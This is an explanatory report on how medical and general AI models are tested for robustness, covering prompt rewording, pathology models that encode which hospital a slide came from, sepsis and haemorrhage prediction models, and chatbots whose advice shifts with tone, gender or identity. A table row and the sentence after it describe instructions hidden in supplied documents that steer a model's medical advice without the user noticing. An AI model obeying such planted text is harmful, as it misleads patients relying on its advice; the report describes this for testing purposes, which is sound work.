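For language models, testers ask the same question in several ways. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) recommends reporting the share of questions a model gets right under every wording, its average accuracy, and the share it gets right under at least one wording. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, each worded 10 ways, and is right 90% of the time with each wording. If it fails the same 10 questions under every wording, all three figures are 90%. If it fails each question under exactly one wording, the average is still 90%, but the first figure is 0% and the third is 100%.

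Rewording benchmark questions usually lowers models' scores. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that on paraphrased questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, 28 models scored lower than on the original wording, five scored about the same and one scored higher. The models' ranking hardly changed, so the benchmark can still help a buyer choose between them, but its scores are a less reliable guide to how often the chosen model will be right.

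Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, think researchers have exaggerated how sensitive models are to the wording of prompts. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates, and found that much of the apparent sensitivity came from rigid scoring, which marked correct answers wrong when their wording differed from the expected answer. Such differences can still cause real errors when software reads the answer. A loan officer will understand "do not approve" as well as "refuse", but software that looks only for the word "refuse" may miss it.

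*JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark for models that grade other models' work, points out that testers also have to separate the effect of wording from a model's ordinary randomness. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) cites earlier research in which even strong open models did much worse under their least favourable wording, and it was often impossible to predict which wording that would be.

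### Several properties measured together

Most benchmarks measure one property at a time. *An Empirical Study of Accuracy, Fairness, Explainability, Distributional Robustness, and Adversarial Robustness* (Singh, Varshney and colleagues, 2021) compares gradient-boosted trees, random forests, logistic regression and neural networks on all five properties in its title. Its eight datasets cover US mortgage applications, poverty in Mexico, American incomes, a Portuguese bank's marketing, bank accounts in East Africa, US medical spending, German credit and heart disease, but not criminal justice.

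They measured fairness by dividing the rate of favourable decisions for a disadvantaged group by the rate for an advantaged one, so 1 means equal rates. To test adversarial robustness, they ran an attack that needs only the model's decisions and recorded how small a change could alter them. For seven of the datasets, they tested distribution shift by holding back a distinct subset, such as mortgage applications from 11 north-eastern states.

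No type of model did best on everything. Gradient-boosted trees were the most accurate on seven of the eight datasets. They and random forests withstood attacks best, but they also lost the most resistance to attack when the data shifted. Accuracy fell by 10–15% for some models on three datasets, and fairness also declined sharply. Reweighting the training data made decisions fairer, but it usually lowered accuracy slightly and sometimes greatly reduced resistance to attack. Developers who improve one property should therefore retest the others.

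The mortgage results show that a single measure can mislead. Logistic regression approved Black applicants at a quarter of the rate for White applicants, while gradient boosting approved them at 0.95 times the rate. The lenders themselves approved 85.7% of Black applicants and 94.1% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.91. But a model that approved everyone would have a perfect ratio of 1 and an accuracy of 93.6%, the share of applications the lenders approved.

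The study is stronger evidence that these properties can conflict than it is for buying a particular model. Each attack run used only 20 records, and the shifted part of the German data contained only 37 people, so each decision changed accuracy by 2.7 percentage points. The attack measure also did not account for which fields a real applicant could alter.

### What the benchmarks leave out

General robustness benchmarks often leave out how hard an attack is to carry out and who would benefit from it. RobustBench assumes that the attacker knows everything about the model and can change every pixel slightly, but it includes neither of these factors. A loan applicant can add 600 to a stated income far more easily than remove a missed payment from a credit bureau's file. A benchmark for lending would have to treat the second change as harder.

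Inputs can also change in several ways at once. A hospital may replace its scanners in the same year that it starts treating older patients, and testing each change separately may miss their combined effect. For example, Koh and colleagues found that a satellite-image model's performance differed between world regions only when they also tested it on later years.

None of TableShift's 15 tasks compares earlier cases with later ones. *When to Trust a PFN* includes a dataset split at the collapse of Lehman Brothers in September 2008, after which interest rates and consumer confidence changed abruptly. A split like that can show that a model would have failed in a crisis, but not how quickly it deteriorates in ordinary years, which a lender needs to know to decide when to test it again.

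Accuracy is also a poor guide to whether a decision threshold is suitable. Suppose a model correctly identifies 90% of tumour patches and 90% of healthy ones. On the WILDS slides, where half the patches contain a tumour, 90% of the patches it flags would contain one. In a laboratory where only 5% of patches contain a tumour, that share would fall to 32%, though accuracy would still be 90%. The laboratory might well choose a higher threshold, and the benchmark doesn't measure how stable the model's decisions would be at that threshold.

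These benchmarks score only the model's output, not how people act on it. A pathologist might notice that a slide has an unusual colour and distrust the result, or might accept it because the model has been right all morning. *LAION-C* tested people, but only to compare how well they and the models recognised images.

ImageNet-C gives a model no credit for declining to answer. Every image has a correct label, even when thick fog obscures it, so a refusal would lower the model's score. In a hospital, the right response to a badly blurred scan is often to take another one.

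These tests seldom cover the models that institutions buy. The 186 models in Bunzel's comparison are published research models from 2018 to 2024, and RobustBench's attacks require access to a model's internal workings, which few vendors give. The TableShift results come from models that researchers trained themselves. A lender can use those results to see which methods tend to cope with a new population, but it has to run its own tests on a vendor's product.

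### The argument that robustness follows competence

In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers could put less effort into measuring robustness separately, because a model becomes robust on a task once it has mastered it. If they are right, robustness benchmarks will matter less as models improve, and a buyer could treat very high accuracy as evidence of stability.

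One study tested nine language models that anyone can download on 100 questions from each of six datasets. Each model answered each question 24 times, under different combinations of wording, number of worked examples, kind of meaningless noise and level of randomness in its answers. A model counted as robust on a question only if all 24 answers matched. Accuracy explained 92.4% of the variation in robustness.

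High accuracy alone doesn't explain this result. If a model were right 97% of the time and its errors fell at random, it would get all 24 versions of a question right only about 48% of the time. On IMDB, where the task is to tell whether a film review is positive, the models were 95–97% accurate and gave matching answers on 81–94% of reviews. Their errors were evidently concentrated on a few difficult reviews, and they handled most of the others reliably.

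The same figures also limit the claim, because 6–19% of reviews received more than one answer even on one of the easiest tasks. This worst-case flip rate exceeds the 3–5% error rate. Some of the disagreement may be ordinary randomness, but a patient or borrower would face that too.

The 92.4% also comes from pooling very easy tasks with very hard ones, so it is less useful for choosing between models for one task. On a set of yes-or-no reading questions, two models from the same family differed by one point in accuracy, yet one was consistent on 78% of questions and the other on 56%. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found mostly supporting results in another benchmark, on reading tables. But on its questions about financial reports, the least accurate model, with 4% correct, had the highest robustness score, because consistent failure raises that score.

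The remaining datasets in Ashury-Tahan and colleagues' experiment contained exam questions, graduate-level science problems and pairs of chatbot answers to compare. All six have an answer key, and nobody gains if the model gets a question wrong. Loan and bail decisions differ on both counts. No model can master predicting who will default, because the outcome depends partly on events that haven't happened yet, and applicants have a reason to mislead the model. The researchers acknowledge that their conclusions may not extend to strong attacks or to changes in meaning, and they didn't test commercial models that users can't download.

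In other studies that tested attacks, accuracy has been a poor guide to robustness. In *Tabular Bench*, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) used standard training to produce credit models with similar accuracies of 66–70%, but under attack their accuracies ranged from 0% to 53.6%. Ordinary noise can also have different effects on models that otherwise perform equally well, as it did on the three models in RISED's test on synthetic patients.

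The argument is more convincing for harmless rewordings of routine text tasks. *Benchmark Health Index* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected results from the technical reports of 117 models released between 2025 and April 2026. The average score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, was 83%, weighted towards stronger models, compared with 61% for the nine models in the robustness study. If higher scores still go with more consistent answers, today's leading models should answer such questions more consistently than those nine did.

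If a hospital's language model sorts patients' messages by topic with high accuracy, the hospital could expect fairly stable answers when messages are reworded, and could check this with a few hundred examples. It couldn't assume the same stability from its sepsis model, because accuracy on complete records doesn't show whether an alert would still appear if a blood result were missing.

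## Testing models that read medical images and patient records

A hospital has to test its model to know how it handles a blurred scan or a missing blood result, and some tests require much more work and data than others. Anyone with stored scans can add noise to them in an afternoon. Comparing results across laboratories requires tissue slides from several of them, and external validation requires thousands of patients with known outcomes.

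### Simulated faults in scans

Scans can have faults when a patient moves, the equipment is noisy or a technician positions something badly. In *Understanding the robustness of vision-language models to medical image artefacts*, Cheng, Ong and colleagues (2025) added faults like these to medical images and showed them to vision-language models, which take a picture and a written question and reply in text. Even tests this easy to run are rare, and a review of 213 brain tumour studies recorded none that measured the effect of added noise.

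The test had three tasks: finding brain tumours on MRI, disease of the macula on optical coherence tomography (OCT, a scan of the retina), and pneumonia or COVID-19 on chest X-rays. Each task used 200 images, half of them showing disease. Cheng and colleagues altered the images with noise, motion, uneven brightness, cropping and rotation. They applied each at a weak strength that left the image readable and at a strong one meant to make a diagnosis impossible.

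They tested the general models GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (two versions) and Llama 3.2, and the medical models BiomedCLIP and MedGemma. Much stronger models have since replaced the general ones, so the method is now more useful than the scores.

| Task | Average accuracy, original images | Relative change with weak faults | Share of strong faults flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumour, MRI | 64.5% | −3.3% | 19.4% |
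| Macular disease, OCT | 60.2% | −9.1% | 12.8% |
| Lung disease, X-ray | 60.4% | −10.5% | 11.5% |

The changes are relative, so accuracy on X-rays fell by about six percentage points, to roughly 54%. Half the images show disease, so guessing would score 50%, and the models lost more than half of their small advantage over guessing.

In some tests, accuracy also rose or fell much more than the averages show. Noise cut BiomedCLIP's accuracy on X-rays from 76.0% to 46.6%, while cropping raised the newer Claude model's accuracy on MRI by 13.3%, to 73.9%. Cheng and colleagues think cropping helped by removing blank background. They didn't report how often individual diagnoses changed, so many could have changed even where the average change in accuracy was small, as it was for MRI.

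Refusals make the scores harder to interpret, because the study counted them as wrong answers. On X-rays with simulated motion, GPT-4o caught 80.9% of diseased cases when it had to answer with only a category, but 33.1% when the prompt told it to reason step by step. Cheng and colleagues attribute such drops to more frequent refusals. A hospital should count refusals separately, since a doctor reads the image after a refusal, whereas a patient with a false "normal" may go home.

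Whether a model rejects an unusable image also depends on which answers it may give. The newer Claude model flagged 62.9% of very noisy MRI scans when it could answer freely, but 5.1% when the prompt allowed only a category such as "diseased" or "normal". Developers often want short answers that other software can read, but they should include "cannot assess" among the permitted answers, because otherwise the model loses its main way of rejecting a bad scan.

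Some of the missed faults matter less. The older Claude model never flagged strongly rotated MRI scans, but a radiologist can turn them the right way up.

Cheng and colleagues also tested MedGemma on retinal photographs with real faults, from a collection covering 147 Chinese hospitals. Its accuracy was 41% lower on poor but readable photographs than on good ones, although it flagged 78% of the unreadable ones. The good and poor photographs show different patients, so the difference may not be entirely due to image quality. Adding faults to clean photographs avoids this problem, but the study added them one at a time, and real faults often occur together.

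### Whether a model groups tissue by disease or by hospital

Pathologists diagnose cancer from thin slices of tissue, usually stained purple and pink with the dyes haematoxylin and eosin (H&E). Every laboratory cuts, stains and scans its slides a little differently. These differences have no medical meaning, but a model can learn to recognise them.

PathoROB, a benchmark published in *Nature Communications* in June 2026, tests how far this has happened in pathology foundation models, which turn each small patch of an image into a long list of numbers. Developers then train a simpler classifier on those numbers to make a diagnosis. According to BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute that helped build PathoROB, the benchmark contains around 100,000 patches from 34 medical centres, covering 28 biological classes, such as tumour and normal tissue.

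Two patches with similar lists are neighbours. The benchmark's *robustness index* takes each patch in turn, finds its $k$ nearest neighbours from other slides and counts two kinds:

- $b_i$, the neighbours of patch $i$ with the same biology but from a different hospital
- $h_i$, the neighbours of patch $i$ from the same hospital but with different biology

It ignores neighbours that match on both or neither, because they can't show which factor brought the patches together. The index is

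$$RI=\frac{\sum_i b_i}{\sum_i (b_i+h_i)}.$$

Suppose a tumour patch from Hospital A has 11 nearest neighbours. The index excludes seven of them because six match the patch in both tissue type and hospital, and one, a normal patch from Hospital B, matches it in neither. Of the remaining four, three are tumour patches from other hospitals and one is normal tissue from Hospital A. If every patch had neighbours like these, the index would be 3/4. An index of 1 means that all the counted neighbours share the patch's tissue type but not its hospital, and 0 means that they all share its hospital but not its tissue type.

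*Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, 2025) presented an earlier version of the index, which divided the number of neighbours with the same cancer type by the number from the same hospital. Only one of ten models, Virchow2, scored above 1. The newer index leaves out neighbours that match on both cancer type and hospital, which the earlier one included in both counts.

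PathoROB found weaknesses in all 20 models it tested. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for prostate cancer models, reports that those 20 models scored between 0.463 and 0.877 on PathoROB. BIFOLD reports that a simple classifier could identify which hospital an image patch came from with 88–98% accuracy, using the numbers the models produced from the patch. Larger models trained on more varied data did best, along with models trained on written reports as well as images.

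### From a hospital's signature to a wrong diagnosis

A model can encode which hospital its input came from without making mistakes because of it. Such mistakes become a risk when a developer trains a diagnostic classifier on data in which hospital and disease are correlated.

Suppose Hospital A, a cancer centre, supplies 900 tumour patches and 100 normal ones, and Hospital B, which runs a screening programme, supplies 100 tumour patches and 900 normal ones. A classifier that used only the hospital's signature would label every patch from A as tumour and every patch from B as normal. It would be right on 90% of new patches with the same mix but would miss every tumour at Hospital B.

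BIFOLD describes a mistake of this kind, in which a model confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because it came from a hospital that the model had associated with healthy tissue. De Jong and colleagues looked for the same pattern in ordinary errors. Their classifier gave each patch the most common label among its nearest neighbours, and whenever that label was incorrect, they checked which hospitals the neighbours with that incorrect label came from. They limited this check to two cancer types with images from five hospitals each, so about 20% of those neighbours should have come from the patch's own hospital if the hospital made no difference. For the model Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest of those neighbours came from the patch's own hospital.

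In *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026) tested 20 pathology models on three of PathoROB's datasets. The table shows results for five of the models on Camelyon, a set of lymph-node images. The accuracy figures come from nearest-neighbour classifiers and give each class equal weight.

| Model | Accuracy, tumour or normal | Accuracy, which hospital | Robustness index | Patches on which hospital outweighs or equals biology |
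|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 98.8% | 95.7% | 0.806 | 12.9% |
| CONCH | 97.1% | 95.4% | 0.662 | 22.5% |
| UNI2-h | 98.6% | 98.6% | 0.515 | 37.0% |
| Phikon-v2 | 95.4% | 99.9% | 0.019 | 93.2% |
| Hibou-L | 97.1% | 100.0% | 0.013 | 99.3% |

CONCH and Hibou-L distinguish tumours from normal tissue equally well, but their robustness scores are very different. A buyer who compared only their accuracy would have no reason to prefer either one. The two models' results are also a clear exception to the idea that a model becomes robust once it has mastered a task.

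The last column comes from a measure that Grisi and colleagues designed because the robustness index ignores many patches. On Camelyon, only 10–46% of patches, depending on the model, had any informative neighbour among the nearest 11. The index therefore compares models on different parts of the data. The new measure looks further out until it has found the five nearest patches of each informative kind. If $D_b$ is the average distance to those with the same biology from other hospitals, and $D_h$ the average distance to those with different biology from the same hospital, the patch's margin is

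$$\frac{D_h-D_b}{D_h+D_b}.$$

With distances of 0.30 for $D_h$ and 0.20 for $D_b$, the margin is 0.20, which was also the median for the two best models. A negative margin means the hospital matters more than the biology for that patch. Every model had some patches with negative margins.

Grisi and colleagues then trained classifiers on data in which they gradually strengthened the link between hospital and diagnosis. Models with higher median margins lost less accuracy, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.93 at hospitals represented in the training data and 0.64 to 0.85 at new ones. The older index predicted the losses at represented hospitals about as well (0.86 to 0.92), so it remains a reasonable way to rank models. The margin may be better for finding the particular patches on which a model is vulnerable, but Grisi and colleagues have yet to demonstrate this use. Both measures need a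 label for whatever causes the difference, so they cannot detect unrecorded causes.

### Repairing the models, and staining the same tissue twice

In the PathoROB study, correcting the images' colours and adjusting the numbers the models produced reduced errors but didn't eliminate them. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) instead trained the models further. The average robustness index of ten models rose from 0.72 to 0.87, and all ten did better on a test of adversarial attacks. The extra training included no data from the Camelyon hospitals, so the models hadn't simply memorised those hospitals' signatures.

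Filiot and colleagues work at Waiv, a company that has released two of the improved models, so an independent replication would be useful. The repair was also uneven, and one model, Phikon, still scored only 0.244 on Camelyon afterwards. Developers now advertise their PathoROB scores, so buyers should also check that improvements hold on data from hospitals outside the benchmark.

Hospitals differ in their patients as well as their laboratories, so comparing a model's results across hospitals does not separate the two effects. Researchers can isolate the laboratory's effect by staining or scanning the same tissue in several ways. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* used controlled staining and scanning to test seven models on soft tissue tumours. The results were encouraging, particularly when the training data included a few slides with different staining.

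A tester can simulate the staining when new slides would cost too much. In *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation*, Schoenpflug, van den Berg and colleagues (2026) alter images to match staining properties they have measured. A hospital could use this approach to check how its model would respond to a laboratory's colours before accepting that laboratory's slides.

### One clinical fact, many entries

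Patient records vary in less visible ways. A US hospital may record uncomplicated type 2 diabetes under the code E11.9, while a record from before October 2015 will probably have 250.00, from the previous edition of the coding system. A doctor's note may read "T2DM". The same fasting glucose level may appear as 126 in milligrams per decilitre or as 7.0 in millimoles per litre. If the software loses the unit and the model treats 7.0 as milligrams per decilitre, a moderately raised level becomes one so low that few people would survive it.

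A hospital can test whether a model's decisions depend on how a record is worded or coded by taking several hundred real records, replacing each entry with an equivalent one and counting how many decisions change. Someone who knows the coding system should check the replacements. Replacing E11.9 (type 2 diabetes without complications) with E11.65 (type 2 diabetes with high blood sugar) adds a fact to the record. Replacing the diagnosis with a prescription for metformin, a common diabetes drug, can also change the record's meaning, because doctors prescribe metformin for other conditions too.

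When testing a model with missing fields, the reason for the gap matters. A blood test may be missing because the doctor thought the patient looked well, which is evidence about the patient's health, or because the laboratory's computer failed, which is not. Deleting results at random simulates the computer failure but not the doctor's choice. The tester should also reproduce how the hospital's software handles gaps, such as by inserting an average or repeating yesterday's value.

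Epic's current sepsis model gives unreliable scores in the first hour if the patient has no complete blood count, a routine test. Epic recommends disregarding those scores, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis within that hour without a blood count. These patients made up between 9.8% and 30.1% of sepsis cases, depending on the health system.

At the University of Michigan, where the exclusion was largest, Wong and colleagues set the threshold to catch 60% of the remaining cases, which is only about 42% of all sepsis cases. Doctors probably recognise some of the excluded patients on arrival, but a hospital shouldn't count them among those the model will catch. A hospital that is slow to run blood counts can expect more excluded patients.

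The outcome can also have several definitions. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a researcher explains that Epic defined sepsis by billing codes when it evaluated its first model, whereas the Michigan team used a clinical definition. Some of the gap between their results may therefore come from the different definitions.

### Models at new hospitals

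In that 2021 Michigan evaluation, Epic's first model missed 67% of sepsis cases. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* reports that the model's AUROC was 0.63 and that 12% of its alerts were correct. Epic has since replaced the model, but more than 100 organisations were still using it in August 2025.

The first version used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics often suspects an infection already, so the score could rise too late for a warning to help. Epic's 2022 revision addressed this problem, replaced the regression formula with decision trees and let each hospital tune the model on its own records.

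Wong and colleagues ran both versions on the same patients. The first had AUROCs from 0.65 to 0.84 across the four health systems, and the second from 0.82 to 0.92. The second version's AUROCs were still 0.80 to 0.90 when they counted only predictions made before doctors had ordered antibiotics, cultures or a lactate test, so its accuracy didn't come only from signs that doctors already suspected sepsis. But at the threshold that caught 60% of cases, 74–87% of the patients it flagged didn't have sepsis.

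A model already in use can influence the outcomes used to test it. The study counted a case as sepsis only if a doctor had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert might prompt a doctor to order both. Sepsis rates didn't change noticeably after the hospitals switched versions, so a large effect of this kind is less likely.

Some models lose less accuracy in outside tests than the first sepsis model did. Patel and colleagues pooled five outside studies of Epic's model for unplanned readmissions and found an AUROC of 0.70, close to the 0.73 Epic reported.

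A model for postpartum haemorrhage (severe bleeding after birth) did much worse. Its developers had reported an AUROC of 0.93 on US births from 2002 to 2008. *External Validation of a Machine Learning Model to Predict Postpartum Hemorrhage* reports that the model's AUROC was only 0.60 on 87,662 deliveries at eight hospitals in the north-eastern United States between 2015 and 2024. The researchers then trained a new model on local data with the same inputs, and its AUROC was 0.75.

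The refitted model still overestimated the risk of bleeding, an error that AUROC doesn't detect. A hospital that prepares extra blood for women whose predicted risk is above a set level would therefore prepare it for too many of them.

The cause of the original drop is hard to identify because the hospitals, the period and the treatments had all changed. Meyer, Carver and colleagues (2024), in *External Validation of Postpartum Hemorrhage Prediction Models Using Electronic Health Record Data*, identified another possible cause. Some hospitals estimate blood loss by eye and others measure it, and models built on estimates didn't work well where staff measured. Refitting helped less there, and the best new model reached only 0.64. A hospital should therefore find out how the developers measured the outcome before paying for refitting.

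### When a diagnosis is worth money

All these tests concern accidents and ordinary differences. In *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (2019), Finlayson and colleagues argued that health care also gives people reasons to manipulate a model's inputs. Payment in the United States often depends on the diagnoses and procedures that hospitals and doctors record, and some already choose codes that bring in more money. If an insurer uses a model to approve claims, they also have a reason to look for entries that the model will accept.

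The argument shows that there is a motive for manipulation, but not how often it happens. The patient who edited photographs to obtain weight-loss injections shows that people do alter medical images for gain, but that patient tried to get past a pharmacy's checks, which is poor evidence of what hospitals do to insurers' models. Comparing claims before and after an insurer introduces a model would provide better evidence. If the codes the model favours become more common while patients' laboratory results stay the same, manipulation is one likely explanation, though better record-keeping is another.

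An insurer can test for the weakness without waiting for that evidence. Staff usually have some choice over which codes they enter, but they can't easily change a result that a laboratory machine sends directly. A tester could take refused claims, try every set of codes that the doctor's notes could support, and count how many refusals become approvals.

### What a clinical trial adds

A randomised trial can measure what happens to patients when doctors use the model, which none of these tests can. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, which Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in January 2026, mammograms were read either by radiologists with AI support or by the usual two radiologists without AI. Screening with AI support detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common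 in the AI group, but that difference could have been due to chance.

This trial is much stronger evidence of benefit than any robustness score because it covers the whole process, including imperfect images and radiologists who overrule the model. Random assignment also means the two groups of women were alike apart from chance differences.

But hospitals can learn little from a trial about inputs that it rarely or never included. Suppose a scanner fault affects 1 examination in 10,000 and makes the model miss any cancer in the affected images. About 53,000 women had AI-supported screening, so around five of their examinations would have been affected. If 1 woman in 150 has cancer, there is about a 3% chance that any of those five women had it, so the trial would almost certainly have produced the same result without the fault.

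A tester could add the same fault to 1,000 stored mammograms with known cancers and find the problem in a day. The hospital would also need to show some of the altered images to its radiologists to learn whether they would notice the fault and repeat the scan. It should run these tests again before it installs a new type of scanner, because a trial on other machines can't show how the model will read the new images.

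## Testing language models that give medical advice

A chatbot must extract the facts from whatever a patient types, whereas a sepsis model reads numbers from fixed fields. Two people with the same chest pain may describe it very differently, and their messages may include misspellings, a long personal history or false information. Researchers test how such differences affect the advice by changing one thing about a medical question and comparing the responses. The standard for a good response depends on what they changed.

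| What changes | Example | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Style and typing errors | The patient types in capitals or adds "I guess" | The same advice, or a question if the wording leaves a symptom in doubt |
| Stated identity | The patient mentions a high income | The same advice, unless the fact matters medically or limits what the patient can do |
| Irrelevant detail | The patient describes a delayed train | The same advice |
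| False statement | The patient names a blood test that doesn't exist | Advice based on the other facts, with a note that the model doesn't recognise the test |
| Instructions hidden in supplied material | A document contains text meant to steer the model | The same advice as without the instructions, and ideally a warning to the user |

Hidden instructions can change a model's medical advice without the user noticing (*Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*).

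### Typing errors, extra spaces and a worried tone

Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, made nine kinds of change to 61 cancer cases and 147 health questions from Reddit. They left out conditions that depend on a patient's sex. Simple software added typing errors, extra spaces or exclamation marks, or put the text in capitals or lower case. For the other four kinds, a language model swapped the patient's gender, removed any mention of gender, added hedges such as "maybe" and "kind of", or made the language more "colourful" with words like "wow" and "really".

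Four models answered the questions: GPT-4, Llama-3-70B, Llama-3-8B and Palmyra-Med, which is built for medicine. Llama-3-8B then read each answer and recorded whether it told the patient to manage at home, to see a clinician, or to get a test or other medical resource. The researchers ran each question three times and subtracted the changes that appeared when they repeated the original question. The table shows the remaining changes in advice on managing at home, averaged over the four models.

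| Change to the message | Advice changed | Changed to less care | Changed to less care, wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colourful language | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| Gender removed | 7.4 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
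| All capitals | 5.4 | 3.6 | 2.9 |

*Percentage points above the rate for repeated runs of the original message.*

Colourful language had the largest effect, but it is also the hardest change to defend as label-preserving. Extra spaces don't alter a patient's meaning, whereas "really, very tired" sounds worse than "tired", so a doctor might reasonably respond differently. That would justify recommending more care, but half of the extra changes were towards less care. Uncertain language raises a similar difficulty, because "I think I have chest pain, maybe" gives a doctor less information than "I have chest pain".

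The direction of the changes also varied. Typing errors mostly shifted the advice towards more care, while almost all the changes caused by lower-case text were towards less care. A hospital would worry more about lower-case text, even though it caused fewer changes in total.

Overall accuracy on these questions didn't fall, so better answers elsewhere must have offset the extra cases in which the models wrongly told patients to stay home. The answer key was incomplete, though, with clinicians' answers available for 80% of the cancer cases and 60% of the Reddit questions.

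Gourabathina and colleagues also tested diagnosis on 1,333 exam-style and skin cases, in four formats that included simulated conversations between a patient and a doctor. Here accuracy did fall, by 5 to 9 percentage points for every change in every format. Such similar drops are surprising for changes as different as capital letters, typing errors and a swapped gender, so part of the loss may come from something the altered runs had in common. Running the original cases through the whole procedure again would help to rule that out.

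*TRUSTMH-BENCH* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) altered characters, words and whole sentences in mental health texts at three strengths. It tested six general models (GPT-5.1, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.2) and six specialised ones (SoulChat2, Simpsybot, PsycoLLM, MentalLLaMA and two sizes of Meditron3). Every model became less accurate at sorting posts by mental disorder as the changes grew stronger. Simpsybot's accuracy fell the most, from 50% to 21%.

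The second task was to reply supportively to someone in distress, with GPT-4.1 grading the replies out of 5. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell from 4.59 to 1.92, the steepest drop of the twelve models, while the specialised models declined more gradually. Some of the low-scoring replies may have been appropriate. If a message is badly garbled, asking the person to write it again may be the best reply, but a grader looking for empathy and helpfulness could well mark it down. Human counsellors would need to read a sample of the low-scoring replies to check whether this happened.

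### How medical students responded to the same changes

A change in a model's advice is easier to judge when compared with how people respond to the same text. In *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) made that comparison with 800 versions of 200 cases. They applied the gender and tone changes from the earlier work to 100 cases. For the other 100, they had GPT-4 turn each written case into a conversation between a patient and a doctor, and then into a summary of what the patient had said.

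GPT-4, Llama-3-8B, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and Palmyra-Med answered three yes-or-no questions: whether the patient could manage at home, should come in, and needed a test or other resource. For each version, three people from a group of 36 US medical students, whom the paper calls clinicians, also answered. The students often disagreed, with agreement beyond chance of only 0.2 to 0.4 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

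The students recommended managing at home about 37 percentage points more often than the models, which almost never recommended it and almost always recommended a test. This cautious advice might protect some patients, but a clinic that followed it would soon run short of appointments.

MedPerturb's best-known conclusion is that gender and tone affect models more than they affect people. The evidence for it is weaker than it looks, because of how the researchers measured stability. They used *mutual information*, which describes how well the answer to the original case predicts the answer to the altered one:

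$$\text{MI}=\sum_{a,b} P(a,b)\,\log_2\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}.$$

Here $a$ is the answer to the original, $b$ is the answer to the altered version, and $P$ is how often each answer or pair of answers occurs. The students scored higher on nearly every comparison.

But mutual information can't be high when the answers hardly vary. A model that recommends managing at home for 1 patient in 100 and never changes its answer would score only 0.08 bits. A student who recommends it for half of all patients and changes the answer in 20% of cases would be far less stable but score 0.28 bits. The real models answered almost all "no" to one question and almost all "yes" to another, so the comparison may reflect their one-sidedness more than their sensitivity to tone. The flip rates in *The Medium is the Message*, after subtracting flips between repeated runs, are better evidence that such changes affect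 models, though that study had no human comparison.

The result was reversed with conversations and summaries, which affected the students more than the models. Students who read a summary recommended managing at home over 30% more often than those who read the original case, and recommended tests and other resources about 20% less often, while the models' recommendations barely changed. The researchers did count changed answers for this part, and the students' answers changed about 20% more than the models'.

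Some of that gap comes from the study's design. No student saw two versions of the same case, so an apparent change in answer could just reflect two students disagreeing. The models' one-sided answers also left little room for change.

The students' shift towards home care is harder to dismiss, because disagreement alone would not push their answers in one direction. The summaries contained only what the simulated patient had told the simulated doctor. If the doctor never asked about a symptom, it was missing from the summary, and the students could hardly consider it. They may therefore have been right to change their answers, in which case the models changed theirs too little. A hospital that uses a model to summarise patients' messages should show the summaries to some doctors and the original messages to others, and check whether their decisions differ.

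Chang and colleagues classed MedPerturb as clinically implausible because it changes patients' gender, but the summaries are plausible, since hospitals already use language models to write them.

### When the patient says who they are

Swapping the gender in a message changed the advice on managing at home 7.8 percentage points more often than repeating the message did. Because everything else about the case stayed the same, this is fairly direct evidence that gender affected the advice. When Gourabathina and colleagues added extra spaces to messages, errors were about 7% more common for women than for men. That comparison is less direct, because the women and men in the data had different complaints.

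The researchers then removed all mention of gender and asked each model to guess it. The advice still changed at different rates for patients the model guessed were women and those it guessed were men. Deleting the gender field from a form may therefore not make a chatbot's advice independent of gender. However, the guesses may have depended on the patient's complaint. If a model guesses "woman" whenever a message mentions anxiety, a gap between the two groups could instead reflect a difference between anxious patients and everyone else.

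A much larger study used 1,000 emergency department cases, each in 32 versions that differed only in how they described the patient. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026) summarises the results from nine models and more than 1.7 million answers. The models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment more often for patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ than for the reference group. They recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ groups as for other patients. They also recommended advanced scans more often for patients with high incomes.

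Some differences of this kind are appropriate. "Rest at home and drink plenty of fluids" is poor advice for someone with no home, so a model may be right to suggest another plan for a homeless patient. No such reason would justify recommending more scans for richer patients. Testers should decide in advance which labels may affect which recommendations, or they will count sensible adjustments as bias.

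Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025), in *New Model, Old Risks?*, repeated the exercise on GPT-5 with 500 emergency cases, the same number of labels as before and an unlabelled version for comparison. GPT-5's decisions varied with identity at least as much as those of the older GPT-4o, and it seemed worse on several measures. A hospital shouldn't assume that a newer model has solved the problem, although this result covers only one pair of models, both since replaced.

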